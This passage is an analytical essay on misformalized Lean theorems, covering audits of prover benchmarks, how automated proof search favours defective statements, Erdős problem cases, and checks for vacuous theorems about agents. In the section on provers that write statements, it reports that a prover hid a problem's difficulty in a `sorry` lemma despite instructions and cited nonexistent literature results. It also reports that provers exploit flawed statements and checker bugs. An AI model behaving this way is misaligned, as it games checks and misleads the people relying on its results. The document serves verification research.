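| The conclusion is "P or not P" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A definition is `sorry` | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the statement is `sorry` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of declarations with any pattern | 1.9% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

The most common pattern is an existence claim that any object satisfies, such as "there is an x such that x = x". The pattern most likely to mislead a reader of agent theory is probably a concept defined as `True`. If an author defines `Safe p` as `True`, the theorem "every policy is safe" looks impressive, but the faulty definition makes its proof trivial.

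The patterns catch only crude faults, so the low percentages in the last row are not error rates. Lee and colleagues also had another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge each file. It rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files as faithful, the highest share among the five models. It rated 2.2% as vacuous, 5.9% as unfaithful, and the remaining 46.8% as capturing the exercise only in part. The researchers haven't calibrated these ratings against expert reviews, so they use the ratings only to compare models.

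Codex, a coding agent built on GPT-5, could read Lean's error messages and try again. With GPT-5 alone, at least one statement compiled for 44.1% of the exercises, and with Codex this rose to 95.5%. But the share of files the judge rated faithful rose only to 51.2%, and the share it rated vacuous rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

A human contributor to the project wrote a formula for the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ with the inverses in the wrong order, and Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the mistake. Another error came from the textbook. One of its problems is to prove that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave a remainder of 1 when divided by pⁿ. This makes sense only if n is at least 2. For n = 1, Lean evaluates n − 2 as 0, so the exponent is p⁰ = 1. If p = 3, the statement then says that 4 does not leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, which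 is false. Aristotle, an automated prover, found this counterexample, and the project added the condition n ≥ 2.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statements

A prover's developers may report a score based on statements that nobody has compared with the original problems. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the miniF2F releases of three provers. All 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B passed the main check, with no `sorry` and no unexpected axioms. Eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs failed a stricter check because they use a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The Goedel-Prover-V2 release contained no proofs, only the benchmark's statements followed by `sorry`. The reported score may still be correct, but nobody can verify it from the release.

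Yang and colleagues also used a language model to score how closely the statements match the original problems. In the miniF2F test set that they examined for DeepSeek, 15.2% of the statements appeared misaligned. This is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert labels, although the two methods may not have identified the same statements. If the figure is about right, a valid proof of the formal statement may fail to solve the original problem in roughly one case in seven.

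The share of misformalized statements can be higher when AI models also write the statements. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines 314 machine-translated statements with proofs. An automatic check found that 73.6% were true and non-trivial, but only about 43% seem to capture the original problem, a rough estimate based on one person's review of 45 examples. For a problem whose answer is 129, one proved statement was that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

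### What carries over to theorems about agents

None of these audits covers agent theory, so their percentages don't show how often theorems about agents are misformalized. The rate could be lower, because someone who formalizes their own theorem usually understands it better than a model that translates exercises in bulk. It could also be higher, because Mathlib's definitions, which most benchmark statements rely on, cover little of agent theory.

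The same mistakes can easily occur in formalizations of agent theory. For example, truncated subtraction can hide negative regret. The claim that a safe policy exists is too easy to prove if it doesn't also require the policy to perform its task, much as the Sylow exercise is too easy without a condition on p.

The methods for finding mistakes carry over less well to agent theory. When Lean refutes the statement about M and N, the translation must be wrong, because the original is plainly true. If Lean refutes a new conjecture about corrigible agents, the conjecture may be false even if the translation is right. A one-line proof of an olympiad problem is a warning sign, but it is weaker evidence of a mistake in a new theorem about agents, because nobody knows in advance how hard the proof should be. For example, `safe_optimal` has a one-line proof, and nothing is wrong with it.

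*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes another check, for problems with exactly one correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The check flagged 225 statements, including 17 that two AI judges had both rated as faithful. Both judges changed their verdict on all 17 when told that Lean had accepted two answers. This check is often unavailable in agent theory. For example, a theorem that every aligned agent defers to people has no numerical answer to vary.

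An answer can be provably correct and still only restate the question. Lee and colleagues point out that a solver who is asked for the order of each element of a group could submit "the order of that element", and Lean would accept a trivial proof that it is correct. Similarly, `best V` is a correct answer to "which policy is optimal?" whenever an optimal policy exists, but it doesn't help anyone choose an action.

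The most serious problem is the lack of a reference text. *ProofPatch* (2026) reports that mechanical tests of a formal statement alone catch only 5% to 8% of unfaithful statements. The rest are consistent and true but about the wrong thing, and reviewers can find them only by comparing them with the informal text. Reviewers can check Thornley's shutdown theorems against a published text, but for the deference principle in *From Axioms to Algorithms* they have only a short English explanation. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) adds that expert reference versions in Lean are expensive, and that writing one may require solving the formalization problem itself.

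Open problems in mathematics are a closer comparison, since their answers are unknown. *h1* (2026) describes faults in Formal Conjectures, a collection of such problems in Lean. For example, a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was still open at the time, omitted the condition that the spaces be Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without this condition, the statement has counterexamples that are irrelevant to the real conjecture. Topologists can recognize the omission because they agree on what a manifold is, but researchers have no comparable agreement on what makes an agent aligned or safe.

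*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that certifying that a formal statement matches the intended question is a job that "currently belongs to nobody", and that journals should require this certification and credit whoever does it. Lee and colleagues already have one mathematician prepare each statement and another review it. The same arrangement could work for agent theory if authors first wrote in ordinary language what each definition is supposed to mean, including which agents it should admit and exclude.

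## Why automated proof search changes the risk

Most of the audits above estimate how many statements in a collection are defective. Someone reading a machine-proved theorem instead needs to know the share of defective statements among the proved ones. Automated provers can make this share much higher.

A prover succeeds when the kernel accepts its proof, even if the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. A defective statement is often far easier to prove than the intended one. People also read machine proofs less closely than human ones, so they are less likely to notice that a proof was too easy. If these premises are right, defective statements will be over-represented among the "solved" ones.

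### How large the effect could be

Suppose a prover attempts 1,000 open problems, and 50 of the formal statements are defective. It settles 90% of the defective statements but only 2% of the sound ones. That makes 45 empty successes and 19 genuine ones, so about 70% of its successes are empty. If it settled half of the sound statements, it would have 475 genuine successes, and the empty share would fall to about 9%.

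In general, if a fraction d of the statements are defective, and the prover settles a fraction e of those and a fraction s of the sound ones, the empty share is de / (de + (1 − d)s). With e at 90%, this gives:

| Defective statements | Settles 2% of sound ones | Settles 10% | Settles 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 70% | 32% | 9% |
| 30% | 95% | 79% | 44% |

The left-hand column is realistic for hard open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 problems (2.5%) posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators and stated in Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), five AI models tried 68 harder conjectures with a budget of $300 for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

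Provers are improving quickly, which reduces the share of proved theorems that are empty on any fixed set of problems. But people will also use better provers on harder problems, where their success rate on sound statements may be as low as before.

Inspection can sharply reduce the share of empty successes in later searches. If reviewers find and discard the 45 statements with empty successes, 5 defective and 931 sound statements remain unsettled. A later prover with the same success rates on these would produce about 4.5 empty successes and 18.6 genuine ones, so the empty share would drop from 70% to 19%.

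### Testing the premises

The premise about acceptance is plainly true of many evaluations. Lean's own leaderboard requires only that a solution be correct and pass Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submission proves exactly the statement in a trusted file. A prover doesn't have to look for defects to benefit from them, because a search over many possible proofs will tend to find an easy one if it exists. (Provers have occasionally exploited bugs in the checker too, but here the problem arises even if the checker works perfectly.)

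It is less clear whether defective statements are easier to prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, reports an audit of 100 of them that found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than intended.

Even if only 3 in 100 statements are weakened, they can account for most of a prover's successes. At that rate, 1,000 statements would include 30 weakened ones. If a prover proves 90% of those and 2% of the other provable statements, it gets 27 easy proofs and about 19 others, so 59% of its successes are easy ones. If disproofs also count as successes and the prover refutes 90% of the unprovable statements, 77% of its successes come from statements that are too weak or false. These figures are only a rough guide to open problems, because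 the 100 statements were a sample of solved problems, textbook facts and tests.

A small error in a formal statement can remove nearly all of the difficulty of proving it. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. Above the degree of the polynomial these coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

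Another definition was meant to describe groups with polynomial growth. It required the number of elements reachable in at most n steps to be at most C × nᵈ for all n, including n = 0. One element, the identity, is reachable in 0 steps, but the bound there is 0 unless d = 0, so the definition admitted only finite groups. Mikhail Gromov proved that every finitely generated group with polynomial growth is virtually nilpotent, meaning that it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. This is a deep theorem, but the faulty definition makes it trivial, because in a finite group the subgroup containing only the identity is nilpotent and has finite index.

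People don't read automatically generated proofs, but they often do read the statements. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). In July 2026, a colleague sent him 12 pages of AI-generated mathematics that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a Lean version, which another AI model produced within hours. He scanned the 1,076 lines to make sure they contained only theorems and wouldn't delete his files. He then took under five minutes to check that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts, that it asserted that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled.

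Automated proof search can remove a safeguard against misstated theorems. Someone who works through a proof by hand may notice that it never uses an important hypothesis, or that it ends much too soon. When the search is automated, people may leave the proof unread, which seems reasonable because nobody has to follow a proof that Lean has checked if the statement is right.

Experts do check the formal statements of well-known problems against the originals. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts validate the Lean statement after each of the nine Erdős results, and *Formal Conjectures* requires a manual inspection whenever someone settles an open conjecture. These inspections are also the best evidence that the selection effect is real, because when the maintainers inspect what provers have proved or disproved across the collection, they mostly find misformalizations.

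### Open problems that turned out to be easier

In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev describes using the prover Aristotle on several Erdős problems. He ran it overnight on a few open ones, and it solved number 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections in 1997. The proof was valid, but it probably didn't solve the problem Erdős had in mind. In 1996, Erdős and three colleagues had published a version with different hypotheses, and that version was still open when Alexeev wrote. Erdős seems to have made the problem much easier when he restated it. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

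Problem 728 has a similar fault. Erdős asked for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a and b are both greater than εn, and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. If ε is less than 1, setting b = n gives a trivial solution, because both products equal a! × n! and a can be as large as needed. The corrected statement restricts ε to small values and adds an upper bound on a + b. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem on the website was vague at the time and Erdős's intention was unclear. Aristotle produced a Lean proof in January 2026, and the write-up describes the problem as fully resolved and as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

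A problem's difficulty sometimes depends on one word. Problem 741(i) asks whether every set of whole numbers A for which A + A (the set of sums of two elements of A) has positive density can be split into two parts with the same property. "Density" could mean the limit of the proportion of numbers up to N that are in the set, or the upper or lower limit if the proportion keeps fluctuating. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that AlphaProof Nexus disproved the version with an exact limit and proved the one with an upper limit, while the one with a lower limit remains open. The website changed the wording to "upper density" after the first result.

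The same system also settled a variant of one of Ben Green's listed open problems in which certain functions take real values. Green then clarified that he had meant complex values. The researchers found a candidate counterexample to the complex version numerically, and the system proved that it worked. In this case, the easier result was a step towards the intended one.

Even after the experts' checks, it would be misleading to say that AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements it proved come from seven problems, and that it unambiguously resolved four of those. Whether it resolved problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". It settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138. All nine proofs still establish something, so none is empty.

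### When the prover also writes the statement

So far, the prover has worked on a statement someone else wrote. If it can also add assumptions, it can prove almost anything, and those assumptions may be reasonable.

The Xena Project post describes a reasonable case. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system had formalized the whole argument in Lean. When Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning looked at the code, they found it proved only that the conjecture is false if a deep result in number theory holds. That result, which the post identifies as a 1960s theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, takes more than 100 pages to prove.

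The conditional theorem was useful because mathematicians already accepted the result it assumed, but it was a much smaller achievement than a formal proof of the counterexample. A month later, Alexeev announced a complete version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean for it in three weeks, about half as many as Mathlib had accumulated in nine years.

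An assumption is riskier if nobody has proved it elsewhere. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the failures of AlphaProof Nexus, they found that it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which restated the goal in slightly different words and had `sorry` for a proof. It still did this when told not to. It also relied on unproved lemmas that it described as established results in the literature, when no such results existed.

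These attempts counted as failures because the final proof could not contain `sorry`. If the system had been free to change the theorem, it could have made the missing lemma a hypothesis:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem safe_is_optimal {P : Type} (V : P → ℝ) (Safe : P → Prop)
    (known_result : ∀ p, Safe p → ∀ q, V q ≤ V p) :
    ∀ p, Safe p → ∀ q, V q ≤ V p :=
  known_result
```

The hypothesis is the conclusion under another name, yet Lean accepts the theorem and the axiom list contains no `sorryAx`. The theorem isn't vacuous, since a policy type with a constant V satisfies the hypothesis. Nobody would miss the assumption here, but it could be one field of a long structure, or follow from three fields that each look harmless. Jason Rute, in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), mentions that assumptions can also be hidden in contradictory variables declared before the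 theorem.

Letting the prover write definitions is worse, because it can keep revising them until a proof goes through. Suppose a system could prove the intended theorem for 20 of 1,000 problems. Each set of definitions it writes has a 5% chance of being defective, and it can prove the resulting theorem for 90% of the defective sets. With one set per problem, it produces on average 45 empty proofs and 19 genuine ones, as before.

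Suppose the system can now rewrite the definitions until it finds a proof or has tried 20 versions. For a problem it can't really solve, the chance of an empty proof is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. It ends up with about 590 empty proofs and still only 19 genuine ones, so 97% of its proofs are empty. This assumes that each version is an independent draw, which is probably too pessimistic for a careful system and too optimistic for one that favours definitions that make the proof easier.

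Human mathematicians also revise definitions when a proof fails, often rightly. For example, the failed attempt to prove that a divergence is never negative shows that the handwritten formula needs a guard. But a mathematician who has found a proof will usually still check whether the new definition is the one they wanted. If a system's only criterion is that the kernel accepts the proof, nothing prompts it to make that check.

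Letting the prover fill in even a single value can change what a statement means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of finding the value of 1 / 2 × 2. If the problem doesn't specify a type, a solver can answer 1 as a rational number or 0 as a natural number, because division of natural numbers rounds down. Lean will accept either. Declaring the answer's type in advance prevents this.

Comparator can stop a prover from changing a statement, or any definition it depends on, but only if there is a trusted copy to compare with. Rute notes that a trusted party has to write that copy. If one system has written the definitions, the theorem and the proof, there is no trusted copy, and comparing the file with itself can't detect errors in the statement or definitions.

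### Provers that find the faults

When a prover finds an easy proof by exploiting a bad definition, the proof can also show people exactly what is wrong with the definition. There is plenty of evidence from 2025 and 2026 that this happens.

In one of Alexeev's examples, the Lean version of problem 480 required the wrong variable to be nonzero, and Aristotle refuted it using a junk value. Mathematicians had found a counterexample to problem 56 in 1994 that involves the number 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize it, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with numbers as small as 2, which revealed that the conjecture lacked a hypothesis. Counterexamples from DeepMind's AlphaProof often led people to change the problem statements, so when Alexeev wrote his account, none of the formal solutions on the Erdős problems website came from AlphaProof.

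Provers can also find errors in mathematics written in ordinary prose. Buzzard had two AI models write an exposition of some theory he needed for his work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he read it without noticing a mistake. He then gave it to the developers of another AI tool, who told him the next day that the tool had found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. Buzzard says a counterexample is much more useful than being told that an argument is hard to follow.

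A prover's failures can also be evidence that a set of statements has few defects. If each of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős independently had a 5% chance of being defective, and a model had a 90% chance of settling any defective one, the model would have about a 4% chance of settling no defective statements. Four models settled none, so the set probably contains few statements with defects that make them easy to settle. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the statements and reviewed those that an AI system had translated.

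However, automated refutation can miss unprovable statements. In the audit of 100 statements, four were unprovable as written, but AlphaProof didn't disprove any of the statements in its runs on that set. A refutation also doesn't always mean that the translation is faulty, because the original conjecture may itself be false. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph exists, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it doesn't (problem 74).

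The main limit is that a prover can't refute a statement that is true but too weak, and will prove it instead. Contradictory hypotheses are easier to catch, because one can use the prover separately to try to derive `False` from them. But a safety constraint that every agent meets, like the one in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, is neither false nor contradictory. A prover could show that the constraint always holds, but only if someone gave it that claim to prove.

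Strong provers reduce the risk if people use them to look for errors in statements as well as to prove them, and if someone follows up on the results. *Formal Conjectures* uses provers this way, and its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. About 35% of these were mistakes about Lean's types and operations, such as forgetting that the natural numbers include 0. A research group that asks an AI system to prove one theorem about the group's own model of an agent, and then publishes the proof, still runs the risk because nobody has used the system to look for errors in the statement.

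### The Riemann hypothesis and a theorem about agents

The selection argument seems at first to apply fully to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. An AI system found the proof, nobody could read all 17 million lines, and the problem had resisted everyone for more than 160 years. Suppose that, before the proof, the Lean statement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, and that a system had a 90% chance of proving it if it was defective and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it wasn't. By the formula above, a proof would then have had a 47% chance of being empty, and that chance would have been higher for a harder problem.

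In this case, the suspicion was fairly easy to check, because the statement is short and relies on Mathlib's well-tested zeta function, whose default value at 1 is harmless. Eleven months before the proof, Elliot Glazer wrote in Rute's thread that he thought people had already scrutinized the statement thoroughly. It was also an obvious target for anyone with a prover, so an easy proof of a defective version would probably have turned up earlier. After the proof appeared, experts certified the statement separately, and two tools confirmed that it matched the standard one.

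According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line goal for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude agents wrote, cross-checked and proved all the intermediate statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparison tool matched the final statement with Mathlib's own, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Some of the intermediate statements may well be misformalized, but that can't undermine the final theorem, because a lemma that doesn't mean what its name suggests is still true, and the kernel has checked that the goal follows. Only the definitions that the goal itself depends on have to be right.

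In a theorem about agents, most of those definitions are the project's own, so checking them takes much more work. Similarly, Timothy Chow thinks, as he writes in Rute's thread, that it is much harder to establish that Lean has validated some theorem in a preprint than to check a claimed proof of a famous conjecture, because an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the paper's.

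Many theorems about agents are much easier to prove than the Riemann hypothesis, so a prover may prove a large share of the sound ones. But if 30% of the statements are defective, which is plausible when one system writes all the definitions, a prover that proves half of the sound ones will still produce a set of theorems that is 44% empty. Reducing that share to 9% would require a defect rate of about 5%, and someone would have to check the definitions to achieve that.

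## Checks that detect an empty theorem

Reading a definition closely isn't the only way to find out whether a theorem is empty. Several checks can be run on the statement itself, some of them automatically, though each misses certain faults. Here is an invented theorem to try them on. It has two faults, and it concerns the agent with a door, a corridor and an end state:

```lean
import Mathlib

inductive Place
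  | door | corridor | endState

def Act : Place → Type
  | .door => Fin 2
  | .corridor => Fin 3
  | .endState => Fin 0

abbrev Plan := (s : Place) → Act s

theorem cautious_is_safe (leave harm : Plan → ℝ)
    (range : ∀ p, 0 ≤ harm p ∧ harm p ≤ leave p ∧ leave p ≤ 1) :
    ∀ p, leave p = 0 → harm p / leave p ≤ 1 / 100 := by
  intro p never
  rw [never, div_zero]
  norm_num
```

`Fin n` is a type with n elements. `leave p` is the probability that an agent with plan p leaves the building, and `harm p` is the probability that it leaves and hurts someone. The quotient `harm p / leave p` is the conditional probability of harm, given that the agent leaves. The theorem is that this quotient is at most 1% for every plan under which the agent never leaves.

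As before, the end state leaves the agent with no plans. Giving that state one action (`Fin 1`) restores the six plans, but the theorem then depends on a division by zero.

### Exhibiting a witness

To exhibit a witness, the author proves that concrete values exist for all the theorem's variables and satisfy all its hypotheses. Here that means proving

`∃ (leave harm : Plan → ℝ) (p : Plan), (∀ q, 0 ≤ harm q ∧ harm q ≤ leave q ∧ leave q ≤ 1) ∧ leave p = 0`

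Nobody can supply p, so the check exposes the empty type. As with `safe_optimal`, finding values for the other variables alone would not.

With one action in the end state, setting both functions to 0 everywhere and choosing any plan gives a witness. The theorem now passes the check, although it still has no content. People tend to choose the simplest witness, which is often the degenerate case they should be worried about, so it helps to ask for a second witness that makes the conclusion nontrivial. In this example, that would be an agent that sometimes leaves, but none exists because the theorem assumes `leave p = 0`. For a claim about prediction or optimality, the second witness should be an agent with a real choice. Asking for one would have exposed the continuity axiom in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, since no agent with a strict preference satisfies it.

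Witnesses don't reveal a conclusion that is too weak. Every agent is a witness for that paper's safety constraint.

### Why ideal agents are harder to exhibit

A finite decision problem is a short list of numbers, and checking hypotheses about it is mostly arithmetic. If the agent acts forever, the value of a policy is an infinite sum, and the author has to prove it converges. If the environment is also random, the witness needs a probability measure on infinite histories. Mathlib has the standard theorem for constructing one, but the author still has to put the environment into the form the theorem requires.

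Ideal agents such as AIXI are harder to exhibit because their definitions refer to a huge class of environments. Exhibiting AIXI would require formalizing the class, proving that a program can enumerate it, giving each environment a positive weight, and proving that an optimal policy exists. This could easily take more work than the theorem being checked. If the theorem is stated for any countable class of environments, a class of two (the prize is always on the left, or always on the right) can serve as the witness, but a theorem about AIXI's own class has no such small instance. For agents that reason about each other, there may be nothing to exhibit until someone proves that their mutual predictions can be consistent.

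Pure mathematics has the same problem. The theorem that Daura Serrano and colleagues partly formalized is about a kind of curved space whose only known complete examples are the Wolf spaces. Constructing a Wolf space in Lean would provide a witness, and they name this as a top goal. Until someone does it, there is only indirect evidence that anything satisfies their definitions.

### Testing the hypotheses

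Another approach is to assume everything the theorem assumes, including its variables, and try to prove `False`. For the example, one line is enough:

```lean
example (p : Plan) : False := Fin.elim0 (p .endState)
```

The plan p would have to supply an element of `Fin 0`, and `Fin.elim0` turns such an element into a proof of anything. The automated version by Ammanamanchi and colleagues uses the tactics `omega` and `simp`, which can find simple conflicts such as x < 0 and x > 0. Failure to derive a contradiction is weak evidence of consistency, because a contradiction may exist but be hard to prove. Once the end state has an action, the hypotheses are consistent, so no contradiction can be derived from them.

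If the theorem already has a proof, it can be tested without any search by replacing the conclusion with an opaque proposition, one about which nothing is known, and checking whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof would work for any conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. However, this tests only the proof at hand. The printed proof of `cautious_is_safe` rewrites the quotient in the conclusion, so it fails to compile with an opaque conclusion, and the theorem passes the test even though there are no plans. The test would have caught a proof that used `Fin.elim0`. It is therefore more useful for provers that exploit contradictions than for authors who haven't noticed them.

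One way to "try to prove the negation" is to keep the hypotheses and prove the opposite conclusion. If there are no plans, it is also true that every plan that never leaves has a risk above 1%. For a theorem that already has a proof, this is logically the same as deriving `False`, but a colleague will probably find a pair of opposite theorems about safety more persuasive.

The other check is to try to refute the whole statement. This finds statements that a default value has made false, such as the one about the sets M and N, but it can't expose a vacuous theorem, because a vacuous theorem is true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker tries small cases, including the integers from −10 to 10, and uses tactics that work on decidable statements. Comparisons of real numbers aren't decidable in this sense, so a theorem about real-valued utilities may need to be restated with rational ones. Isabelle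 has a more powerful tool, Nitpick, which looks for finite countermodels. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that adapting such tools to dependent types is still hard. This matters for agent theory because policy types are usually dependent.

One can also delete the hypotheses one at a time. `cautious_is_safe` doesn't need `range`, so it would hold even if `harm` and `leave` weren't probabilities, which is suspicious for a theorem about conditional probability. This check can miss the simplest contradiction, because a theorem that assumes P and ¬P may need both. It also produces false alarms, since a redundant hypothesis is often harmless, as in the linear algebra exercise that assumes finite dimension without needing it.

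### Searching for missing guards

The static checkers by Ammanamanchi and colleagues are Lean programs that search each expression for risky operations. When a checker finds a division a / b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the hypotheses and reports the division only if the attempt fails. This is better than searching the hypotheses for the text "b ≠ 0", because other hypotheses, such as 0 < b, also imply that b ≠ 0.

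In the example, the checker would need to prove `leave p ≠ 0` from hypotheses that include `leave p = 0`, so it would report the division. These checkers also suggest fixes, but the obvious one here, adding `leave p ≠ 0` as a hypothesis, would make the hypotheses contradictory and the theorem vacuous again. Replacing `leave p = 0` with `leave p ≤ 1/1000` doesn't work either, because the quotient is 1 if both probabilities are 1/1000. The author needs an assumption that connects leaving with harm.

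About 60% of valid guards are proved automatically. The rest cause false alarms, often because the guard is a field of a structure or part of a type, such as the type of positive real numbers. Language models can help filter these out. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83% of hand-labelled warnings correctly, but it dismissed about one in seven of the genuine ones.

The bigger limitation for agent theory is that the checkers cover only some operations. The published list includes division, natural-number subtraction, square roots and logarithms, but not infinite sums, suprema or integrals. The checkers would therefore miss the problems in the examples of the agent that walks in circles forever and the agent that names a number. Adding the missing operations seems straightforward because their guards are known, but proving those guards automatically would be harder.

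Another checker looks for quantification over empty types such as `Fin 0`. In the example, `Fin 0` is inside the definition of `Act`, so a checker that doesn't unfold definitions would miss it.

### Known cases and second versions

Definitions can be tested like ordinary software, on cases where the answer is known. Counting the plans in the example gives 0 instead of the expected 6. The quotient passes an ordinary test, giving ½ when the chance of leaving and causing harm is ¼ and the chance of leaving is ½. It fails only at the boundary, where the agent never leaves and the answer should be undefined. For this reason, Xu and colleagues instruct their AI judge to try boundary values such as n = 0.

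For a property such as `Safe`, the most useful cases to test are an agent that it should admit and one that it should exclude. An AI that wants a catastrophe is an obvious one to exclude, and testing it against the safety constraint in *From Axioms to Algorithms* would have exposed the fault that a witness does not reveal. This method works only if someone thinks of the right case. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers distinguishes having enough lemmas to trust a definition from having enough to use it conveniently in serious proofs. A definition written for one theorem may have too few lemmas for either purpose.

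A test that takes more work is to have two people formalize the same idea separately and prove their versions equivalent. They should compare definitions, or statements that still have free variables. Proving two finished theorems equivalent is uninformative, because any two true statements are equivalent. If `a` proves `A` and `b` proves `B`, then `⟨fun _ => b, fun _ => a⟩` proves `A ↔ B`, even if `A` is vacuous and `B` is deep.

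If a second author gives the end state one action, the comparison fails and reveals the fault, because 0 plans can't be matched one-to-one with 6. But if that author uses Mathlib's conditional measure for the probability of harm, the two definitions still agree when the agent never leaves, because both default to 0. Avoiding division by `leave p` doesn't help either. The condition `harm p ≤ leave p / 100` is equivalent to the original one under `range`, and for a plan that never leaves, it means only that the agent doesn't leave and cause harm.

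A related test is to derive known consequences. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland checked whether Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Few definitions in agent theory have so many established equivalents.

### Translating the statement back into prose

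In back-translation, one reader sees only the Lean statement and its definitions and writes what they mean in ordinary language. Another reader compares the result with the original claim. A literal translation of the example would be: "If the agent never leaves, the probability that it leaves and causes harm, divided by the probability that it leaves, is at most 1%." The division by zero is easy to see in this version, but a fluent translator might hide it by writing "the conditional probability of harm". The empty type is easier to overlook, because "no actions are available at the end" sounds like a faithful description of a game that ends.

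The table shows what each check can find, assuming any search it involves succeeds. The last column gives the result for the example, first as printed and then with one action in the end state.

| Check | Unsatisfiable hypotheses | Empty type | Junk value | Choice in a degenerate case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fires, then passes |
| Second, nontrivial witness | Yes | Yes | Often | Often | Fires both times |
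| Derive `False` | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fires, then passes |
| Opaque conclusion | Depends on the proof | Depends on the proof | No | No | Passes both times |
| Opposite conclusion | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fires, then passes |
| Refute the statement | No | Existence claims only | If it makes the statement false | No | Passes both times |
| Search for guards | No | Rarely | Listed operations | No | Fires both times |
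| Drop hypotheses | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Fires both times |
| Known cases | Sometimes | Yes | At the boundary | Sometimes | Fires both times |
| Second version | Sometimes | Often | Unless both share the default | Sometimes | Fires, then depends on the version |
| Back-translation | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Depends on the translator |

### Combining the checks

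In *Beyond LLM Judge* (October 2026), Anna Mei and Michael Douglas measured how well a combination of checks works. They are formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. Their method has three parts.

In the semantic part, GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement directly with the source. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean statement into English without access to the code comments, and GPT-5.5 compares the translation with the source. Splitting the work makes a model less likely to detect a discrepancy without reporting it.

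The numerical part converts the statement into Python and evaluates it at sample points. This can expose errors in the source as well as in the translation. One published claim implied that every suitable function has a constant C for which a certain error bound holds for all its Taylor approximations. For eᶻ, the claim would require |z| ≤ C|z|² for arbitrarily small z, which no constant satisfies. The Lean version was faithful, so the language models accepted it, and only the numerical check flagged it. But sampling can easily miss a single bad point or a domain that is too small.

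The vacuity part tests whether trivial tactics prove the statement, and whether the finished proof survives an opaque conclusion.

Mei and Douglas added this last part because of the statement about the zeros of a Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros in the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive, in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed that a sequence contained all of these zeros and that their real parts kept increasing, so the first zero would have the smallest real part. But zeros far along the list have imaginary parts close to 0, and swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero, so some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. This contradicts the assumed ordering. Only the opaque conclusion exposed the problem; the proof compiled, and back-translation and every other method in the comparison rated the statement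 faithful.

That success isn't an independent test, since the check was designed with this case in mind. Mei and Douglas also planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements. Back-translation flagged all 20, while the vacuity check flagged none, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs to test. The two checks seem to complement each other, because a language model detects a hypothesis that doesn't belong but can miss a conflict between hypotheses that both look right.

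Their main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are wrong:

| | Combined method | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors, their own set | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| Correct statements flagged, their own set | 45.1% | 17.6% |
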